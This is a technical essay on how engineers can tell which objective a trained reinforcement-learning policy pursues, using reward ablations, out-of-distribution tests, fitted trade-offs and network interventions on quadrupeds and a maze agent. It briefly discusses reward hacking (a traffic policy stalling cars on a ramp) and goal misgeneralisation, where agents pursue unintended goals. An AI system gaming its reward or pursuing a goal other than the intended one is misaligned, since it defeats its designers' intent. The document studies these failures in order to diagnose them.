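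Reward hacking does not by itself show that a policy pursues reward, though some critics of Turner's view cite it as evidence. A policy that exploits a faulty term has responded to its reward, because training favours whatever behaviour scores well, but it may have learned only that particular trick. The traffic policies that Pan and colleagues trained to maximise average speed kept cars waiting on the ramp, and they could have learned to do so without representing the reward at all. A policy would provide better evidence if it found a way to collect reward that training had never reinforced, and preferred it to the task.

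Part of the disagreement comes from the word "goal". *Two notions of a goal* distinguishes the states an agent acts to bring about from the measure of success that shapes its behaviour during learning. The two can diverge once training stops, because the agent keeps acting but no longer learns. In CoinRun, the coin reward was the measure of success, but the trained agent ran towards the end of the level. A reward breakdown records the measure of success. It is reasonable to guess from it what the policy pursues, since training selected for behaviour that raised those terms, but the guesses need separate evidence.

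### Objectives as compact predictions

Many of these difficulties seem less serious if an objective is only a short description that predicts behaviour well. Shah and colleagues take roughly this view. They count a goal as consistent with a policy's behaviour in a given setting if the policy does well at that goal there. The policy doesn't need to represent the goal internally or want to achieve it. The same policy can have several goals in one setting and different ones in another, so there is no single objective to discover.

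This view lets an engineer check a prediction without working out what happens inside the neural network, and treat two objectives as interchangeable if they predict the same behaviour in every situation of interest. It also explains why the extreme rewards from inverse reinforcement learning are unsatisfying. A reward for doing whatever the policy does takes as long to describe as the policy, and a constant reward is short but predicts nothing. The description "the policy trades tracking against energy as if energy had a weight of about 1" is short and informative, even if the weight could be anywhere between 2/3 and 5/2.

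Langosco and colleagues show how to make the idea precise, building on earlier work by other researchers. They compare two explanations of a path. One treats the policy as an *agent* that heads for some goal, and the other treats it as a *device* that responds to its immediate observations by fixed rules. Each explanation assigns the path a probability, averaged over all possible goals or all possible rules. They tested the method on four kinds of scripted path through a simulated grid. Lower scores (negative log probabilities) mean better predictions:

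| Path | Score as agent | Score as device | Probability of being an agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reaches the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the usual place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Wanders at random until it meets a memorised route | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Reaches the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The method correctly classified the second path as goal-directed, though towards the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues warn that the method quickly becomes impractical in large environments, and that it is hard to assign each goal a probability before seeing any behaviour.

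That choice matters a great deal when two objectives fit the data equally well. For objectives $R_1$ and $R_2$ and observed behaviour $\tau$,

$$\frac{P(R_1\mid\tau)}{P(R_2\mid\tau)} = \frac{P(\tau\mid R_1)}{P(\tau\mid R_2)}\cdot\frac{P(R_1)}{P(R_2)}.$$

In the original CoinRun levels, "get the coin" and "go right" predict almost the same paths, so the first ratio on the right is close to 1. The odds between the two objectives therefore depend almost entirely on what the engineer believed beforehand, and a million more episodes in those levels would hardly change those odds. The objectives are also about equally compact. Either one is good enough for predicting behaviour on those levels, but an engineer who plans to move the coin needs to know which one the policy learned.

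Treating a policy's objective as a prediction about its behaviour also allows for policies that have no objective worth naming. A quadruped might use much the same trot on every surface, correct its balance by simple reflexes, and fall when the reflexes fail. Its reward breakdown would still list returns for tracking, energy and posture, but a description of the gait and reflexes might predict its next fall better than any weighting of those terms.

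## Tests that narrow down what a policy pursues

When several objectives fit a policy's reward breakdown, more episodes of the same kind rarely help distinguish between them. The engineer needs a situation where the objectives would lead to different behaviour, or evidence from training or from inside the network.

| Test | Explanations it can separate | New training runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Make two terms come apart | the policy pursues one term, or another that usually rises with it | none |
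| Remove or reweight a term and retrain | the term shaped training, or made little difference | many |
| Leave the training range | a general skill, or one that depends on the training conditions | none |
| Fit a reward and predict | a consistent trade-off, or a collection of habits | none to many |
| Examine the network | the network uses a quantity, or its behaviour merely correlates with it | none |

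### Three causes of a smaller torque penalty

Here is an invented case. An engineer makes a quadruped's torque penalty heavier and retrains. Scored with the old weight, the logged torque entry shrinks from −0.20 to −0.15. The command is 1 m/s, episodes last up to 20 seconds, and the log divides by the maximum length. Three causes would produce the same entry:

| Cause | Speed | Time upright | Penalty per second upright | Compared with the old policy at the same speed |
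| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More efficient gait | 1.0 m/s | 20 s | −0.15 | 25% smaller |
| Slower walking | 0.75 m/s | 20 s | −0.15 | the same |
| Earlier falls | 1.0 m/s | 15 s | −0.20 | the same |

If there is only one cause, logging speed and time upright is enough to identify it. But these measurements don't show why a slow robot is slow. The policy may slow down wherever moving faster would incur a large torque penalty, or it may have learned only one slow gait. These two policies would behave differently on a hill.

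Real robots can be hard to classify too. When Kordos and colleagues kept their power penalty but removed the robot's view of the terrain, the robot held one front leg far forward to feel for obstacles and walked too little for its cost of transport to be meaningful. A low energy entry in the reward breakdown would not show whether such a robot was efficient.

### Making two terms come apart

Walking slowly and using little torque normally go together. In a simulator, the engineer can reverse this by pulling the robot forward with a force proportional to its shortfall in speed. If the force is strong enough, the robot has to brace against it to stay slow, which takes torque.

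The robot with the efficient gait and the robot that falls early both walk at the commanded speed, so there is almost no pull on them and they should behave as before. A robot that slows down to save torque should speed up. One that has only learned a slow gait should brace, and its torque penalty should grow. The pull might drag any robot along, whatever its policy, so the engineer should also run the old policy with a command of 0.75 m/s and the pull still set for 1 m/s. If that robot speeds up too, the test can't distinguish the two causes of slow walking.

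This test takes a few minutes of simulation and no training, but it assumes the policy can respond sensibly to a force it may never have encountered.

Kordos and colleagues' measurements of foot height show a similar conflict between terms. Low steps save energy without hindering progress on flat ground, but they get in the way on uneven ground. The policy trained with the full method raised its feet 2.28 cm on flat ground and 5.72 cm on uneven ground, so it used more energy to keep moving. The policy trained without the power penalty took high steps everywhere. Training included uneven ground, so these results don't show what the policy would do in an unfamiliar conflict.

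In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) tested a policy in unfamiliar situations. Langosco and colleagues had trained the policy to find cheese in a maze, and during training the cheese was always in a 5 × 5 area at the top right. Mini and colleagues examined about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and to the top-right corner split at some point. The policy reached the cheese in about 71% of them, so neither "get the cheese" nor "go to the corner" describes it well. A test of this kind needs many situations, because ten mazes could have suggested either goal, depending on which ten were chosen.

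Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, prove that ordinary training can leave open which goal a policy pursues. They call a training situation *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is optimal for an unintended goal is also optimal for the intended one. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1 and a share $\alpha$ of the training situations are distinguishing. A policy that pursues the unintended goal everywhere then loses at most $\alpha$ of the intended goal's return on average. If $\alpha$ is 1% and training stops within 0.01 of the best possible average return, it may stop at that policy, though this is not guaranteed.

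Their definition is slightly too weak for choosing test situations, because it counts a situation as distinguishing if at least one optimal policy for the unintended goal does badly at the intended one. If two routes to the corner are equally short and only one passes the cheese, a policy that heads for the corner might collect the cheese by luck. To get a clear result, the engineer needs to put the cheese where no shortest route to the corner passes it.

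Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose training on situations that maximise *regret*, the gap between the policy's return and the best possible return. In their grid-world experiments, current methods for doing this were more robust than training on randomly sampled situations, but still sometimes produced policies that pursued the wrong goal. An engineer could also search for high-regret situations to test a finished policy. This requires an estimate of the best possible return in each situation, and a reward that is correct even in unusual situations.

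### Removing or reweighting a term

To test whether the heavier torque penalty caused the change, the engineer needs to train several policies with the old weight and several with the new one. If the penalty produced an efficient gait, the old-weight policies should use more torque at the same speed. If it slowed the robot down, the old-weight policies should move at 1 m/s again, and if it caused falls, they should keep the robot upright for longer. If the two groups' results overlap, the original improvement may have come from one lucky training run.

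Kordos and colleagues did this for their power penalty, with 12 runs per version. Without the penalty, the robots bounded instead of trotting, and their cost of transport was about four times as high. Three runs per version would probably have been enough to detect a gap that large. Speed error differed by only 0.02 m/s, and based on the published intervals, detecting that difference reliably would take roughly ten runs per version.

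They also varied the weight. As it rose, the cost of transport fell steadily, and so did the difficulty of the terrain the robots reached. A steady trend over several weights is better evidence of a term's role than removing the term once, because a single retrained policy could differ for other reasons.

The power penalty's role also depends on the rest of the reward. With the same power penalty, the cost of transport was 0.28 in the full method, 0.34 when the operating limits became ordinary penalties, 0.43 when extra constraints prescribed the timing of the feet, and 1.53 without limits.

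Retraining without a reward term shows what the term did during training, which may have little to do with what the present policy pursues. In *Acrobotics*, Gagné-Labelle, Atanassov and Havoutis (2025) trained a simulated ANYmal to climb, cross gaps and weave between poles, removing one reward term at a time. Without the torque penalty, only 1.17% of robots completed the course, compared with an expected rate of at least 87% for unmodified policies. Training therefore needed the penalty, at least within the 5,000 iterations they allowed. But the penalty might matter only early on, when it stops the robot from flailing, and the finished policy might not respond to torque at all. Retraining could also miss a term that the policy does pursue, if another term overlaps with it, as a power term might with the torque penalty.

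Another problem is that their torque averages include only robots that finished. Without the torque penalty, the average squared torque was 31,588 (N·m)², about twice the usual value. Removing a reward for trotting instead gave an average of 14,300, just below the expected range of 14,526 to 15,990, but the completion rate fell to 66%. The average may have dropped because robots that used more torque failed to finish, so it doesn't show that the trotting reward wastes effort.

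The expected range is a 90% prediction interval based on four training runs with the unmodified reward. With so few runs, a standard 90% prediction interval extends 2.63 standard deviations on each side, compared with 1.64 if the spread were known exactly, so moderate effects are easy to miss. False alarms are also likely, because 11 removals were tested on three measures, and about three of the 33 results would fall outside their intervals even if no removal had a real effect. The paper claims that removing a penalty on changes in torque significantly affected squared torque, but the value of 14,996 is inside the interval.

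Changing a weight in one direction can also mislead. *Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research* (2026) describes successive rounds of reward tuning for a quadruped. Stability penalties improved tracking up to a weight of −10 but became destructive at −12. Higher tracking weights raised the reward but made tracking worse. Extra torque and joint-symmetry terms made training unstable, and a failed run doesn't show whether a heavier torque penalty would produce an efficient gait.

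Effort penalties do not necessarily cause falls. In *Gait in Eight* (2025), which trains a quadruped directly on hardware, adding penalties to the tracking reward halved the number of falls during training at the same target velocity.

Retraining takes the longest of these tests. *Mind the Phase* (Tommaselli, Godoy and colleagues, 2026) lists median times of 0.6 to 18.7 hours for one training run, depending on the task and the network. Training two versions ten times each would therefore take between 12 and 374 hours on one graphics processor. The influence measure of MacGlashan and colleagues doesn't require retraining, but it describes only the next improvement step.

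### Leaving the training range

A frozen policy can also be tested on heavier loads, faster commands or rougher terrain than it met in training. Suppose that the quadruped carries a load heavier than any in training, which raises the torque penalty at a given speed by 40%. The invented case then predicts:

| Cause | Speed | Time upright | Penalty per second upright | Logged penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
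| More efficient gait | 1.0 m/s | 20 s | −0.21 | −0.21 |
| Slower walking, to save torque | 0.65 m/s | 20 s | −0.18 | −0.18 |
| Slower walking, as a fixed gait | 0.75 m/s | 20 s | −0.21 | −0.21 |
| Earlier falls | 1.0 m/s | 8 s | −0.28 | −0.11 |

With the load, the robot that falls early has the smallest logged penalty, smaller than its −0.15 without the load. The efficient gait and the fixed slow gait have the same torque entries and differ only in speed, so the engineer has to recompute the whole breakdown and list speed and time upright beside it.

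In a published example of such a test, Kordos and colleagues added a control delay to frozen policies that had never experienced it in training. The delay nearly tripled the speed error of the policy trained without a power penalty, and in one run on rough terrain that policy tipped over after about five seconds. The vertical acceleration of its body was also 3.5 times that of the full method, which fits the researchers' view that its gait depends on precise timing.

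The usual measures can be less reliable outside the training range. Gagné-Labelle and colleagues tested their policy and one trained with an earlier parkour method on stairs and boxes harder than any used in training. The earlier method appeared to be better at getting down, but its robots were jumping or falling off and sometimes survived without triggering any of the conditions that end an episode. The more careful policy tipped over while trying to keep its feet on the ground.

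These tests need about the same resources as an ordinary evaluation, but they assume that the simulator is still accurate under the new conditions. A failure is also ambiguous, because the policy may lack the ability or may be pursuing something else. If the loaded robot slows to 0.65 m/s, perhaps its motors can't make it go any faster. Training a fresh policy with the same load would show what speed is possible. A policy that works skilfully towards the wrong outcome, as in the goal misgeneralisation experiments, gives much better evidence of a different objective than one that makes the robot fall.

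### Predicting behaviour in a new environment

If a policy really trades speed for torque, the same exchange rate between the two should explain its behaviour in several environments. The engineer can estimate that rate in some environments and use it to predict what the policy will do in another.

Suppose that the slow quadruped acts as if it maximised

$$-(1-v)^2 - u\,c\,v,$$

where $v$ is its speed in m/s, $c$ is the torque cost relative to flat ground without a load, and $u$ is the unknown weight on torque. The best speed is

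$$v = 1 - \frac{u\,c}{2}.$$

Without a load, $c$ is 1 and the robot walks at 0.75 m/s, which gives $u = 0.5$. With the load, $c$ is 1.4 and the robot walks at 0.65 m/s, which gives $u = 0.5$ again. If $u$ stays at 0.5, the robot should walk at 0.5 m/s on a slope where $c$ is 2. A policy that walks at 0.75 m/s and slows down only under a load would also explain the first two speeds, but it would climb the slope at 0.75 m/s. The slope measurement can distinguish these explanations only because the engineer didn't use it to choose $u$.

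This method takes three evaluations when only one weight is unknown. For a reward with a dozen terms, no formula gives the predicted behaviour, so the engineer would have to train a policy on each candidate reward in each environment to find it. The method also assumes that the frozen policy is close to optimal for the same weights in every environment. A wrong prediction could mean that the policy has no consistent trade-off, that the fitted reward lacks a term, or that the policy is not very good on slopes.

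Any fitted reward should also predict better than a simple guess. Mini and colleagues applied this standard in the maze, although they predicted the policy's choices from features of the maze and did not fit a reward. The features were three distances: the straight-line distance from the corner to the cheese, and the distance from the point where the routes split to the cheese, measured once in a straight line and once in steps. They fitted the prediction on 80% of the mazes and tested it on the rest, using ten different splits. The prediction was right 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese", so it removed 38% of the errors. The test mazes came from the same source as the others, which makes this an easier test than predicting behaviour in a new kind of environment.

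The straight-line distance to the cheese affected the policy's choice even after the researchers accounted for the number of steps. This would count against a simple fitted reward. If the policy maximised a discounted reward for cheese, only the number of steps should matter, because the mouse can't walk through walls. The policy seems to respond partly to how close the cheese looks.

### Looking inside the network

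Behavioural tests cover only the situations someone thinks to try. Looking inside the network can show which quantities a policy uses, but confirming that they affect its decisions requires an intervention.

Mini and colleagues looked at a layer about halfway through the maze network. It has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of activations (the numbers that one layer passes to the next). By eye, they found 11 channels whose strongest activations followed the position of the cheese. This was only a correlation, so they replaced the activations in those channels with activations from other mazes. The policy's most likely action where the routes split changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the other maze had its cheese in a different place, and in 11% when the cheese was in the same place. The channels therefore affect decisions mainly through the position of the cheese, though the 11% suggests that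 they also carry some other information.

The researchers then set a single activation, out of 32,768 in the layer, to a high value. The policy often headed for the corresponding part of the maze instead of the real cheese. They could not steer it to every part of the maze this way, and moving the real cheese worked better, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese. They had chosen the size of the change by hand, using one maze. Even so, the interventions are good evidence that the network represents the position of the cheese and uses it to decide where to go, though they don't show how it represents the corner.

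This kind of work needs no new training runs, but it takes a lot of researchers' time. It is easier when the quantity has a visible position on a map, which a legged robot's torque does not.

Tommaselli and colleagues measured something more general in legged policies: how many independent ways a policy's actions respond to small changes in its observations. They averaged these responses into a matrix, the *Jacobian*, and calculated its *effective rank* from its singular values $\sigma_i$, which measure the strength of each independent response:

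$$\operatorname{erank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\Big), \qquad p_i = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j \sigma_j}.$$

If $k$ responses are equally strong, the effective rank is $k$, and if one dominates, it is close to 1.

One study compared the plain network usual in locomotion with SimBa, which adds normalisation and shortcut connections between layers, training 15 policies with each on a simulated Spot quadruped. Over all states, the effective ranks were almost the same, at 9.85 for the plain networks and 9.77 for SimBa. But SimBa's rank was 1.36 higher when at most one foot was on the ground than when at least three were, compared with a difference of 0.11 for the plain networks. This contrast between the designs depends on how the observations are scaled, and in raw units it was much smaller and not statistically significant.

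Policies with a higher overall rank had less joint jitter in simulation, with a correlation of −0.65 across ten policies, but this is weak evidence that rank affects jitter. Without the smallest plain network, the correlation was no longer significant at the 5% level. The correlation was −0.10 among the plain networks and +0.40 among the SimBa networks, so the overall correlation may mostly reflect other differences between the two designs. According to the paper's appendix, the result does not establish that raising the rank within a design would reduce jitter.

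The researchers also doubled how many times training reused each batch of data. In the largest plain network, the difference between the foot-contact states rose from 0.03 to 1.24, close to SimBa's, but the gait did not improve, and the reward for a regular trot fell from 8.45 to 7.35. Even a reliable link between rank and smoothness would not show whether a policy pursues smoothness, because rank measures how varied the policy's responses are, not what they achieve.

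An intervention like the one in the maze could test the torque case more directly. The engineer could look for activations that track the load on the legs, copy them from a run with a heavy load into a run without one, and see whether the robot slows down.
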